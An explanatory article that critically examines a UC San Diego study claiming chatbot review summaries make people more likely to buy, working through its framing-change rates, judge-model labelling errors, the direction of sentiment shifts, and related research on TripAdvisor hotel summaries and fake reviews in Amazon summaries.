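# The UC San Diego study of AI review summaries and buying decisions

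## What the researchers reported and how the claim is built

On 9 February 2026 the University of California San Diego announced that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The figure comes from an experiment with 70 people, who said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading a review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, this happens because the programs behind chatbots introduce a bias, "in this case a positive framing", into the summaries, and the bias affects what readers do. The university presented the work as the first to show that such biases have real consequences for people's decisions.

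Six researchers at the university wrote the paper behind the announcement, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). Abeer Alessa, the first author, did the work as a master's student in computer science. Julian McAuley, the senior author, is a professor of computer science. The others are Param Somane, Akshaya Thenkarai Lakshminarasimhan, Julian Skirzynski and Jessica Maria Echterhoff. Shopping is only part of the paper's subject. The researchers measured three ways a language model can distort the material it handles: changing the tone of a text, relying too heavily on its opening (primacy bias), and presenting false statements as fact (hallucination). They also tested 18 methods of reducing these distortions. The announcement's other prominent number, a 60% hallucination rate, comes from questions about news, not the purchasing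 experiment.

### Language models and review summaries

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) prepared for Congress, explains that an LLM works by prediction. The model learns from patterns in very large datasets which token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) is likely to come next. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

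To get a summary, someone gives the model a text and an instruction to shorten it. The model writes new sentences by the same procedure. No separate step preserves the reviewer's verdict, so a summary can be fluent and accurate in most of its details but still leave a better or worse impression than the review did.

The San Diego team had models summarise one customer's review, the source review, at a time. Shoppers usually see summaries that combine many reviews. Amazon introduced AI-generated review highlights in August 2023, at first for some users of its mobile app in the United States. These were short paragraphs on product pages about the features and opinions that reviewers mentioned most often. Such summaries are appealing because there are so many reviews, with 125 million Amazon customers having left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in the previous year.

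A reporter for the American business programme Marketplace tried the feature that week while shopping for ant bait. The two leading products had more than 100,000 reviews. The summary quoted in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions?* began "Customers like the appearance and performance of the ant bait" and also mentioned complaints about stickiness. Anastasiya Ghosh, a marketing professor at the University of Arizona, told the reporter that people usually read only the top few reviews and give too much weight to the most recent one. A program that read them all might correct for that. Brett Hollenbeck, a marketing professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more doubtful, because sellers already pay for fake reviews and would now have a reason to use them to influence the summaries.

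Amazon has since described summaries that draw on thousands of reviews and are labeled as AI-generated. It also offers Rufus, a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions about products. The summary of a single review is therefore a simplified stand-in for what most shoppers see, though it is useful for research because it can be compared with one original. But Ghosh's point suggests a different comparison for real shops, where shoppers without a summary would often read only a handful of the thousands of reviews, and that handful may be unrepresentative.

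### What framing means

The idea that wording can change a decision comes from psychology. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

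Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, and the gamble is also the same in both versions. Only the description differs, and most people's preference reversed with it. Researchers have since reported the effect in hundreds of papers, according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*.

Alessa and colleagues use "framing" more loosely, to mean the overall tone of a text, which can be positive, neutral or negative. The framing changes when a summary has a different tone from its source review. An upward shift is towards the positive, for example from neutral to positive, and a downward shift is towards the negative.

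The looser meaning affects what the experiment can show about people. In the disease problem, both descriptions contain the same facts, so a person who switches is being inconsistent. A summary, however, may leave facts out. Suppose a customer writes that a radio sounds good but that its battery dies within an hour, and the summary mentions only the sound. Someone who wants the radio after reading the summary, but would not have wanted it after reading the review, has reasoned sensibly from worse information. The 1981 result therefore only indirectly supports the idea that altered summaries change purchases. Even without that result, one would expect people to be more willing to buy a product after reading that it is good, but an experiment can measure the size of the effect.

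### From preprint to press release

On 3 July 2025 the team posted the paper's first version as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, under a different title, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). They measured what models did to texts but ran no experiment on people, relying instead on earlier research for how the texts would affect readers. Citing Tversky and Kahneman, they wrote that "we assume that a change in framing impacts the user". They also cited a 2024 study as evidence that the framing of a product influences purchases. The university's claim of a first is therefore narrower than it may sound, because the new element was that a language model did the framing.

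On 28 July the team resubmitted the paper, under its present title, to the reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language and computing. They asked for new reviewers, saying the previous review had made no specific technical criticism. On the submission form they answered "No" to the question about human subjects.

Three reviewers responded between 27 and 31 August, giving overall scores of 4, 3 and 2. The lowest score came from anonymous reviewer rs8Y, who thought the biggest problem was that the authors "never actually tested whether these content changes affect human decisions". The reviewer also asked how much alteration it would take to matter, and whether a rate of 10% would be acceptable. The reviewer argued that the percentages lacked meaningful context without some measure of how people respond.

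Alessa and colleagues replied on 15 September, 19 days after that review, with a new section and a new experiment. Participants had made purchasing decisions after reading either original reviews or a model's summaries. The researchers explained in their reply that they had used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. This selection makes sense because the aim was to find out whether a change in framing can change decisions, but it also means that participants did not see a typical sample of summaries.

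A week later the area chair, the senior academic who weighs the reviews, called the new experiment a "pilot study" and suggested it could help the paper explain which alterations matter. The chair thought the research was solid but limited by some of its basic assumptions, and recommended it for Findings, a companion publication to the association's conferences. The paper nevertheless appeared in the main proceedings of a joint conference on language processing in Mumbai in December 2025. Alessa and colleagues had posted the revised version on 30 November, adding the purchasing result to the abstract.

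The condition on the result became harder to see in later accounts. In their reply to the reviewer, the researchers said explicitly that the summaries had wrongly turned positive. The abstract mentions only "a summary of the review generated by an LLM". The university's announcement opens with an equally general statement and explains further down that the researchers chose examples with extreme framing changes, such as negative to positive. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* then said that they had chosen reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. The researchers actually selected for the change between a review and its summary, so a strongly worded review with a faithful summary would not have qualified.

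### The claim as an argument

The researchers did not set out their case in formal steps, but the announcement and the paper together imply an argument with three premises.

1. LLM summaries often change a review's framing.
2. The change tends to be positive.
3. People who read a positively changed summary choose the product more often than people who read the original review.

Conclusion: people who read chatbot summaries are more likely to buy.

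The first two premises concern the output of models. Researchers can test them without shoppers by collecting reviews, having models summarise them and comparing the tone of the summaries with that of the reviews. The results depend on which reviews and models they use and how they measure tone. The third premise concerns people, and only the late experiment addresses it. Each premise could be true while the others are false, so each needs examining separately.

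The second premise depends on the direction of the framing change. In the paper's abstract, the researchers report that models alter the sentiment of a text, but they don't give a direction. The direction appears in the announcement, which attributes the increase in buying to positive framing. An experiment made up entirely of upward shifts cannot establish this premise, because the researchers chose the direction in advance.

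The step from the premises to the conclusion needs scrutiny of its own, even if all three are true. The third premise is about people who have read one kind of summary, and the conclusion is about people who read summaries in general. A little arithmetic shows what lies between them. Let u be the share of summaries with an upward shift, d the share with a downward shift and s the share with no framing change, so that the three add up to 1. Let U, D and S be the average effect of each kind of summary on the chance that a reader buys, compared with reading the source review. The effects are in percentage points, the unit of difference between two percentages. The average effect of reading a summary is then

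u × U + d × D + s × S.

The experiment estimates U, but not D, the effect of a summary that makes a review sound worse, or S, the effect of one that keeps the same tone. S need not be zero, because a short, tidy text might persuade better or worse than a long one with the same tone. As an invented example, if one summary in ten makes the review sound better and raises the chance of a purchase by 30 percentage points, and the other nine have no effect, the average effect is 3 points. If summaries often make reviews sound worse and this makes people less likely to buy, the average could be negative.

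The researchers recognised part of this gap in their reply to rs8Y, where they wrote that it "remains unknown how often the significant change in behavior can occur" from their results. They claimed to have shown that alterations are measurable and can affect decisions when they occur. This claim is more modest than the announcement's opening sentence and much easier to defend.

The conclusion goes beyond the experiment in two more ways. Participants said what they would buy but spent no money, whereas the word "customers" suggests real purchases. The conclusion also covers chatbots in general, while the paper as a whole covers six models. Three of them, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, are small enough for USCC to class as small language models, which need less data and computing power than large ones. A fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo, was already old when the paper appeared. How far the findings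 apply to the much stronger models of late 2026 would have to be tested. This uncertainty affects the first two premises more than the third, because a reader who sees a misleadingly positive summary has no obvious reason to react differently if a newer model wrote it.

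## How the study measured a change of framing

The San Diego team tested the first premise, that LLM summaries often change a review's framing, by having models summarise many texts and using another model to label the tone of each text and each summary. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. This average covers news interviews as well as product reviews, and the rate varied widely between models. An unknown number of the differences are labelling mistakes.

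### The texts and the models

Alessa and colleagues used 1,000 customer reviews from the electronics section of an Amazon dataset that McAuley and two others published in 2019, and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The researchers reasoned that news interviews should be objective, so a summary should be no more positive or negative than the interview. They excluded texts of more than 4,000 tokens so that every model could process each text whole.

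It is unclear how the team chose the reviews. In the preprint they described a random sample, but in September 2025 Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had taken the 1,000 longest reviews, because earlier research had found stronger primacy bias in long texts. The lengths they reported fit the September description better, because the reviews averaged about 2,180 tokens, or very roughly 1,600 words, and few customers write reviews that long. But one example in the preprint, a review of a Samsung tablet, has only about 220 words, whereas the shortest review in the September figures has 790 tokens. The example may have come from a different sample, or the researchers may have shortened it.

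Long reviews probably make changes of framing more likely. A 1,600-word review has room for both praise and complaints, which gives the summariser more to leave out and makes it harder for the judge to choose a single label. Ordinary reviews of a few sentences might show fewer changes.

Six models summarised the texts. The team began with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, and three models from 2024: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. In September they added Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, both from 2025, after a reviewer asked why those families were missing. The number before the B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All six are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The team says the training data for Llama-3-8B ends in March 2023, almost three years before the university's announcement.

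Each model wrote one summary of each text, for a total of 12,000. According to the preprint, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, almost to zero, so a model would write nearly the same summary every time. This makes the test repeatable, but people often use chatbots at settings that allow more variation, and one summary per text can't show how often the tone would differ between attempts.

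### From labels to a rate

GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, labelled each source and each summary. The prompt began "Can you classify the framing of this text (Positive, Negative, Neutral)" and included an instruction to answer only with the label. It contained no definition of framing and no guidance for texts with both praise and criticism.

The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of their source. The researchers wrote it as

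φ = (1/n) × Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ),

where n is the number of texts, cᵢ is the label of source number i, and sᵢ is the label of its summary. The function I equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same, so the sum simply counts the changes. If 160 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, the rate is 16%.

The formula gives every change of label the same weight, so the rate can overstate serious distortion. A mixed review that becomes mildly critical counts as much as a rave that becomes a complaint. The formula also leaves out changes within a label, so the rate can understate total distortion. If a customer writes that a pair of headphones is the best they have ever owned and the summary describes it only as good, both texts are positive and the formula counts no change, although a shopper might well react differently to the two.

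The six models produced these rates:

| Model | Released | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2025 | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Mean of the six | | 22.4% | 30.5% |

With 1,000 reviews, a rate near 15% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The differences among GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models could therefore be due to chance, but Phi-3-mini clearly changed the label of reviews more often than they did.

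The two newest models had higher rates than GPT-3.5-turbo on both kinds of text. The researchers told the reviewer that the new results were consistent with their original findings, although on interviews the new rates were nearly twice as high as most of the old ones. Six models of different sizes are too few to show whether newer models change framing more. The sampling is also unclear. If the team ran the first four models on one set of reviews and the last two on a set of longer reviews, the difference in length could explain part of the gap.

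### The average and the press release

The published abstract gives 26.42% as the average "across all tested models". This is the plain mean of the twelve rates in the table, six for reviews and six for interviews (317.0 ÷ 12). The preprint gave 21.86%, the plain mean of eight rates, and adding Gemma and Qwen raised the average by more than four points.

UC San Diego rounded the combined average for reviews and interviews to 26.5%, but said that the summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in that share of cases. Live Science repeated the figure as a rate for "real user reviews". The mean for reviews alone is 22.4%. The combined average is higher because it includes interviews, which nobody in the purchasing experiment read.

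The 22.4% average gives equal weight to six models that the researchers chose for variety, regardless of how many people use each one, so it does not estimate how often shoppers encounter a change of framing. On these reviews, the rate was 14.5% for Llama-3-8B and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini.

Most of the changes were also small. Alessa and colleagues published a breakdown of which label replaced which for the first four models, and the great majority of changes were a single step into or out of neutral. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or vice versa, made up 1.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's review summaries, 2.1% of Llama-3-8B's, 2.6% of Llama-3.2-3B's and 4.0% of Phi-3-mini's. That averages about one review in forty, far below the quarter of summaries reported to change a review's sentiment at all. For interviews, every model reversed the label in fewer than 1% of cases.

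### How many changes are labelling mistakes?

To check the judge, the team compared the model's answers with customers' star ratings for 500 random Amazon reviews, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. GPT-4o-mini matched the ratings in 92% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo and 89% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also cited earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time and human judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. That work was about the quality of answers to questions, which is a different task from judging tone.

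A framing change depends on two labels, so a mistake in either can create a change that did not happen. Suppose that no summary changes the tone of its source and that the judge independently mislabels 8% of texts. Both labels would then be correct in 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, of cases. In nearly all of the remaining 15%, the labels would differ, except in the few cases where the judge made the same mistake twice. The measured framing-change rate would therefore be about 15%, even with no real changes. GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models had measured rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews.

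Those three models may still have changed the framing, because the judge's mistakes are probably not independent. A summary repeats much of its source. If the judge mistakes a customer's sarcasm for praise and the summary keeps the sarcastic phrase, the judge may well make the same mistake again. The two labels then agree, and the formula counts no change. Some of the 8% may also not be mistakes by the judge. If a customer gives four stars but writes only about a faulty cable, a judge that labels the words negative has read them correctly, and would probably label a faithful summary negative too. For both reasons, the true rate of false changes is probably lower than 15%.

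The true error rate could also be higher than 8% for other reasons. The team tested the judge on random reviews, which are mostly much shorter than those they said they used in the study. A program can also have high overall accuracy but do poorly on neutral texts. If four in five of the 500 reviews had four or five stars, for example, a program that always answered "positive" would be right 80% of the time without recognising a single neutral review. Most of the framing changes involve the neutral label, so accuracy on that label matters most here, but the researchers did not report it separately.

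There is a standard way to correct for a judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain it for judgments with two possible outcomes, which here would be "changed" and "unchanged". Let θ be the true rate of change and p the rate that the judge reports. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge registers a real change (its sensitivity) and q₀ the chance that it correctly registers no change (its specificity). On average,

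p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

When real changes are rare, most summaries are faithful, and each faithful summary is an opportunity for a false alarm. The reported rate is then too high. Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If 8% of labels are wrong, the errors are independent, and each wrong label is equally likely to be either of the other two, q₀ is about 0.85 and q₁ about 0.92. The average rate for reviews then falls from 22.4% to just under 10%. Phi-3-mini's rate falls from 34.5% to about 25%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 16.0% to about 1%. The rates for the two Llama models fall slightly below zero, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain this, as could errors that are less independent than the calculation assumes. The corrected figures are therefore best treated as pessimistic estimates, but the rates for Phi-3-mini, Gemma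 and Qwen remain substantial.

A better correction would need people to label a sample of reviews together with their summaries. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 hand-labelled cases narrow the uncertainty to less than ten percentage points. But the sample has to resemble the texts in the study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which proposes diagnostics for such corrections, warns that a mismatch between the two can introduce bias that the diagnostics would not detect. The San Diego team's 500 reviews do not meet this condition well. They included no summaries or interviews, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the product from one to five stars instead of classifying the framing of the text, as it did in the study.

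The labels for interviews are also harder to check because interviews have no star ratings. A "negative" label could reflect an interview's subject rather than how it was presented. For example, an interview about a flood may seem negative even if the journalist and the guest describe the flood neutrally. The team reported no accuracy figure for interviews, which make up half of the published average and have the higher rates of framing change.

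The researchers also tried 15 methods of improving summaries on three of the models, and none brought the framing-change rate for reviews below 13.6%. This may be because many of the recorded changes were labelling mistakes by the judge, which better summaries could not remove, or because the methods did not work.

### The Samsung tablet

The review of the Samsung tablet shows how hard the labels can be to interpret. The customer first calls the tablet fun and useful for the price, and likes the home pages, the wallpaper and the apps. The customer then complains that eight gigabytes of storage is barely enough, the extra storage does not work as expected, the manual is no help, and the connection sometimes fails. The customer still enjoys the tablet most of the time and finds it light and attractive. In the last paragraph, which begins "I am returning the tablet", the customer expresses disappointment,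 criticizes the weak speakers and a battery that drains quickly, and plans to try a competing product.

GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps first, then the storage, the connection and the battery, and ends with the return. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Alessa and colleagues presented the pair as an example of a framing change.

The formula counts this as a change of framing because the judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Yet everything in the summary comes from the review, and it includes the fact that the customer returned the tablet, which is probably the most useful information for a shopper. The neutral label is defensible because the review contains a good deal of praise. But a customer who returns a product in disappointment has arguably written a negative review, however much of it is praise. If so,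 the judge mislabelled the review, and the negative summary is faithful to it.

The team's two questions to the judge could easily produce different answers here. A reader might well guess that this customer would give two stars, which counts as negative, but still call the framing of the whole text neutral. So a judge that is good at guessing stars may not be good at deciding whether a summary has changed the framing.

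The summary can also be faulted for leaving out the tablet's speed, its low weight and the customer's remark about enjoying it most of the time. A shopper who mainly wanted a light tablet for streaming, and did not care about storage, would have learned more from the original. Someone would have to read a random sample of the pairs to estimate how many of the other changes are similarly ambiguous.

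### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewer HufX thought that forcing one label on texts with both good and bad points might oversimplify them. The team added the exact prompt to the paper and replied that their method was meant to detect broad shifts in sentiment rather than nuances. The tablet review suggests that this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since a text near the border between two labels can change label without a broad shift in sentiment.

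Reviewer rs8Y objected to using one language model to judge others, because if the models share blind spots, the judge may miss the problems it is supposed to find. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had followed good practice by choosing a different and more powerful model as the judge, which avoids self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. They also cited the 92% accuracy. The area chair did not share the reviewer's fundamental concern, provided that the researchers were open about the method.

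The reply deals with self-preference better than with shared blind spots. If the summariser and the judge both read a politely worded complaint as neutral, the summary might lose the complaint's force and the judge would still give both texts the same label. Such cases would make the measured rate too low, whereas random mistakes tend to make it too high. The published results don't show which effect is larger. They give some reassurance about self-preference, because GPT-3.5-turbo comes from the same company as the judge, yet its rate on reviews was no lower than those of the two Llama models.

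A panel of judges is safer than a single judge. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used five models from different developers as judges, excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries, and had people rate the same kinds of text. The models and the people broadly agreed. The San Diego study could have used a similar design, at least on a sample of the reviews.

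The same reviewer argued that some changes of emphasis are legitimate, because summarising always involves choosing what to include and a slight change of tone may reflect reasonable editing. The researchers replied that they had deliberately picked tasks that leave little room for editorial judgement. They wrote that a summary of a review should keep the customer's opinion, and that in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The area chair accepted the argument for reviews but not for interviews, and wrote that if every part of an interview were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization".

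The chair's distinction is sensible, although reviews need some editing too. A customer might praise a camera's packaging, strap and colour at length and then mention that it stopped working after a week. A useful summary would give the failure more prominence than its share of the words. It might sound more negative than the review but convey the customer's opinion more accurately. The researchers are right that a summary should preserve the customer's judgement, but the overall tone of the text is only a rough guide to it.

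### The missing comparison with people

Reviewer rs8Y also pointed out that the study had no human summarisers, so nobody can tell whether a rate of 20% or 30% is worse than what people would produce. The team agreed. They said they aimed to inform decisions about using these models, and that since people could never summarise texts on such a scale, the relevant question was whether the models' biases are acceptable in an automated system.

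This is a reasonable answer for a company deciding whether to put summaries on its product pages, because summaries that mislead shoppers are a problem even if a human summariser would have misled them too. But a human comparison would also have helped check the measurement. If careful people had summarised the same reviews and the judge had flagged changes in 15% of cases, a similar rate for a model would be no evidence of a fault peculiar to models. If the human rate had been 3%, the model's rate would look much worse.

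Research on news provides a partial comparison. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 15,499 BBC article summaries from 27 systems with summaries written by people. They defined a summary as framed if it presents the event through a recognisable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or choosing loaded words. In one example, a person wrote that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a system wrote of a "growing scandal".

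Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and a linguistics expert labelled 320 of the summaries to check the votes. The expert labelled a summary "framed" in 77.8% of the cases where the models voted "framed" and in 16.3% of the cases where they voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to adjust the totals. If the models had voted "framed" for 20 summaries out of 100, the adjusted figure would be 20 × 0.778 + 80 × 0.163, or about 29. The figure rises because, at these rates, the models miss more framed summaries than they wrongly flag. Without human labels, one cannot assume that a judge's mistakes push a rate in a particular direction.

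People framed the news in about 31% of summaries on health and science and 53% of those on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded these rates. Many smaller models stayed below them, possibly because their summaries were too poor to convey any clear interpretation. The larger models' results give some support to the San Diego team's concern, since they suggest that capable models can add more interpretation than people do. But unlike the San Diego team, Pastorino and Moosavi recorded only whether a summary contained an interpretation, without checking whether the article already had the same one, so a summary could count as framed and still match its source perfectly.

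The closest human comparison for newer models comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested five leading systems from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material such as news, scientific papers and legal texts. People who did not know who had written each summary preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They also rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent than the human ones. Even models far stronger than the six in the San Diego study thus had room to improve in faithfulness. The raters did not assess tone, and none of the texts were product reviews, so it is still unknown whether people would preserve a customer's verdict more reliably than a current model.

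## Whether AI summaries make reviews more positive

The argument's second premise is that when summaries change a review's framing, they tend to make it more positive. A high rate of framing changes doesn't establish this, because framing can change in either direction. The San Diego team's own figures for product reviews mostly contradict the premise. Three of the four models with a published breakdown made reviews sound better about as often as worse, and the fourth made them sound worse more than twice as often as better. Studies of the summaries that shoppers see on TripAdvisor and Amazon support the premise more, although part of that evidence depends on a measure that may exaggerate the effect.

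### The direction of the changes

Alessa and colleagues published the breakdown in their preprint. Adding up the changes by direction gives these percentages of each model's 1,000 review summaries:

| Change of label | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
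| Negative to positive | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Total upward | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Positive to neutral | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 21.2% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Total downward | 8.1% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 23.8% |

For GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models, the differences between the numbers of upward and downward shifts could easily be due to chance. The largest of these differences is for Llama-3-8B, with 65 upward shifts and 80 downward. If both directions were equally likely, a difference at least that large would occur more than one time in five. Phi-3-mini clearly had more downward shifts than upward ones.

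The most common change in sentiment for every model was from positive to neutral. The researchers concluded that the models "tend to downplay positive sentiment in product reviews", but seven months later, UC San Diego attributed the increase in purchases to positive framing.

The two statements are compatible if the university meant only the summaries that the researchers chose for the purchasing experiment. Those summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, which happened in 3.7% to 4.0% of each model's summaries. The models more often turned a positive review neutral or negative, in about 7% of summaries for the Llama models, just under 8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 23% for Phi-3-mini.

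The breakdown by direction covers only the first four models. For Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B, Alessa and colleagues gave their peer reviewer the rates of framing change but not the direction of the changes. The published average matches the old and new rates combined, so the totals for the first four models seem to be unchanged. The two newer models changed the framing often, so they could still change the overall result. About 63% of their changes would have to be upward for the six models together to make reviews more positive as often as they made them more negative.

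### Softer complaints and quieter praise

The judge model's mistakes could account for much of the overall framing-change rate, but they are less likely to explain the direction of the changes. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on reviews and on summaries, it should produce about as many false changes from positive to neutral as from neutral to positive. A large difference between the two therefore suggests a real shift. GPT-3.5-turbo moved 74 reviews from positive to neutral and 26 the other way, and it moved 39 from negative to neutral and 5 the other way. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, and the other three models' summaries also shifted towards neutral from both sides.

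Some of this drift may come from differences in style. A customer might write "I LOVE this radio!!!" and a model might summarize this as the customer being satisfied with the radio. The judge could reasonably call the summary neutral, even though it still shows that the customer liked the radio.

The less common changes give the second premise some support. When a neutral review changed label, it became positive two to five times as often as negative, depending on the model. Complete reversals, the most serious errors, were also more often from negative to positive. Across the four models, 71 negative reviews became positive and 32 positive reviews became negative.

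The percentages in the table are also shares of all summaries, so they depend on how many reviews of each kind the models received. If most reviews were positive, more of them could be made to sound worse than better. The preprint doesn't give the mix, but suppose, for illustration, that 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive, 150 neutral and 150 negative. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have made 11% of the positive reviews sound worse (76 of 700) and 35% of the negative reviews sound better (53 of 150). It would have turned 13% of the neutral and negative reviews positive, although such changes occurred in only 4% of all its summaries.

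With a mix like this, someone considering a bad product would see flattering summaries fairly often, even if the model didn't make reviews more positive overall. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the contrast between good and bad reviews would disappear only with about seven negative reviews for every ten positive ones, which would be unusual on Amazon.

The pattern was slightly different for news interviews, where 11.6% to 16.4% of summaries shifted the sentiment upward and 9.8% to 10.6% shifted it downward. The most common change was from negative to neutral, but many neutral interviews also became negative when summarized. So the balance between upward and downward shifts depends on the material as well as the model.

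### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

Joanna Quan and Wenqi Shen of Virginia Tech studied AI summaries that a company actually shows its customers. In *Soft Deception by Design* (2026), they compared TripAdvisor's summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews of those hotels, an average of 107 per hotel. The hotels were in 21 large American cities and had an average rating of 4.3 stars out of 5. The reviews dated from November 2024 to October 2025.

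The researchers scored every text on a scale from −1, the most negative, to +1, the most positive. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23. The largest gap possible was 0.29, because the scale stops at +1. The gap was also consistent across hotels, averaging 1.3 times its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varied from hotel to hotel. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about nine hotels in ten had a summary that scored higher than their reviews.

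The gap was widest for hotels rated between about 2.5 and 3 stars and fell towards zero near 5 stars. Quan and Shen reported a gap of up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels and about 0.2 for good ones. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Since the worse hotels gained more, the summaries made hotels look more alike than the reviews did. This would matter to travellers because the hotels with the largest gaps are the ones they most need to be warned about.

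The scores came from VADER, a program published in 2014 that looks up words in a list giving each a positive or negative strength. It adds up the strengths, with adjustments for such things as negation and emphasis, and converts the total x into a score:

score = x / √(x² + 15).

With this formula, a text's score rises quickly at first and then levels off. A total of 4 gives a score of 0.72, a total of 12 gives 0.95, and a total of 20 gives 0.98. A text with much more praise than complaint therefore scores close to the maximum, which is a problem when comparing one summary with the average of many reviews.

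Suppose a hotel has eight favourable reviews that each score 0.95 and two unfavourable ones that each score −0.5. The average is 0.66. Suppose also that a summary keeps the same balance of opinion, with eight words of praise of strength 2 each and two words of complaint of strength −2 each. Its total is 12, so it scores 0.95, which is 0.29 above the reviews' average even though the balance of opinion is the same. With six favourable reviews and four unfavourable ones, the average is 0.37 and the summary scores 0.72, a gap of 0.35. If all ten are favourable, the gap is only 0.03.

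In these invented examples, the gap grows as guests disagree more and almost vanishes when they all agree. Quan and Shen similarly found a wide gap for middling hotels and a very small one for those near five stars. TripAdvisor's summaries may still be too positive, but some of the 0.23 could come from the scoring method. One way to check would be to take short extracts from a hotel's reviews, in proportion to the opinions in them, combine them into a text as long as the summary, and score that text too. People could also read the reviews and the summary and compare their impressions of each.

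David Holtz of Columbia Business School discussed the study at a Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) called the result striking but asked whether it would hold under other measures of sentiment. He described this as a minor question, but the examples above suggest that the choice of measure could affect both the size of the gap and its relation to hotel quality.

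Holtz's larger objection was that Quan and Shen seemed to assume, from one dataset and one summariser, that AI systems always amplify favourable language. Holtz, who was also a paid part-time visiting researcher at OpenAI, wanted to know how the bias varies with the model and its instructions. Quan and Shen list the single platform and the use of VADER among the study's limitations.

### How fake reviews influence Amazon's summaries

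On Amazon, a positive bias can enter a summary before a language model writes it. Zhai and Ching (2026) describe Amazon's process in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, drawing on the company's public statements and an account by its engineers. Software first finds the keywords that reviewers mention most often, such as "sound quality". It then classifies each mention as positive or negative and combines the results into an overall sentiment for each keyword. A small language model turns these results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords doesn't affect the summary, although it counts in full towards the average star rating.

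Summarizing software picks out themes that reviews share, which gives fake reviews an advantage. Some sellers recruit people online to buy a product and give it five stars in exchange for a refund. Someone inventing praise is likely to write about general merits, such as quality or ease of use, whereas real owners describe more varied experiences, so the fake reviews have more themes in common.

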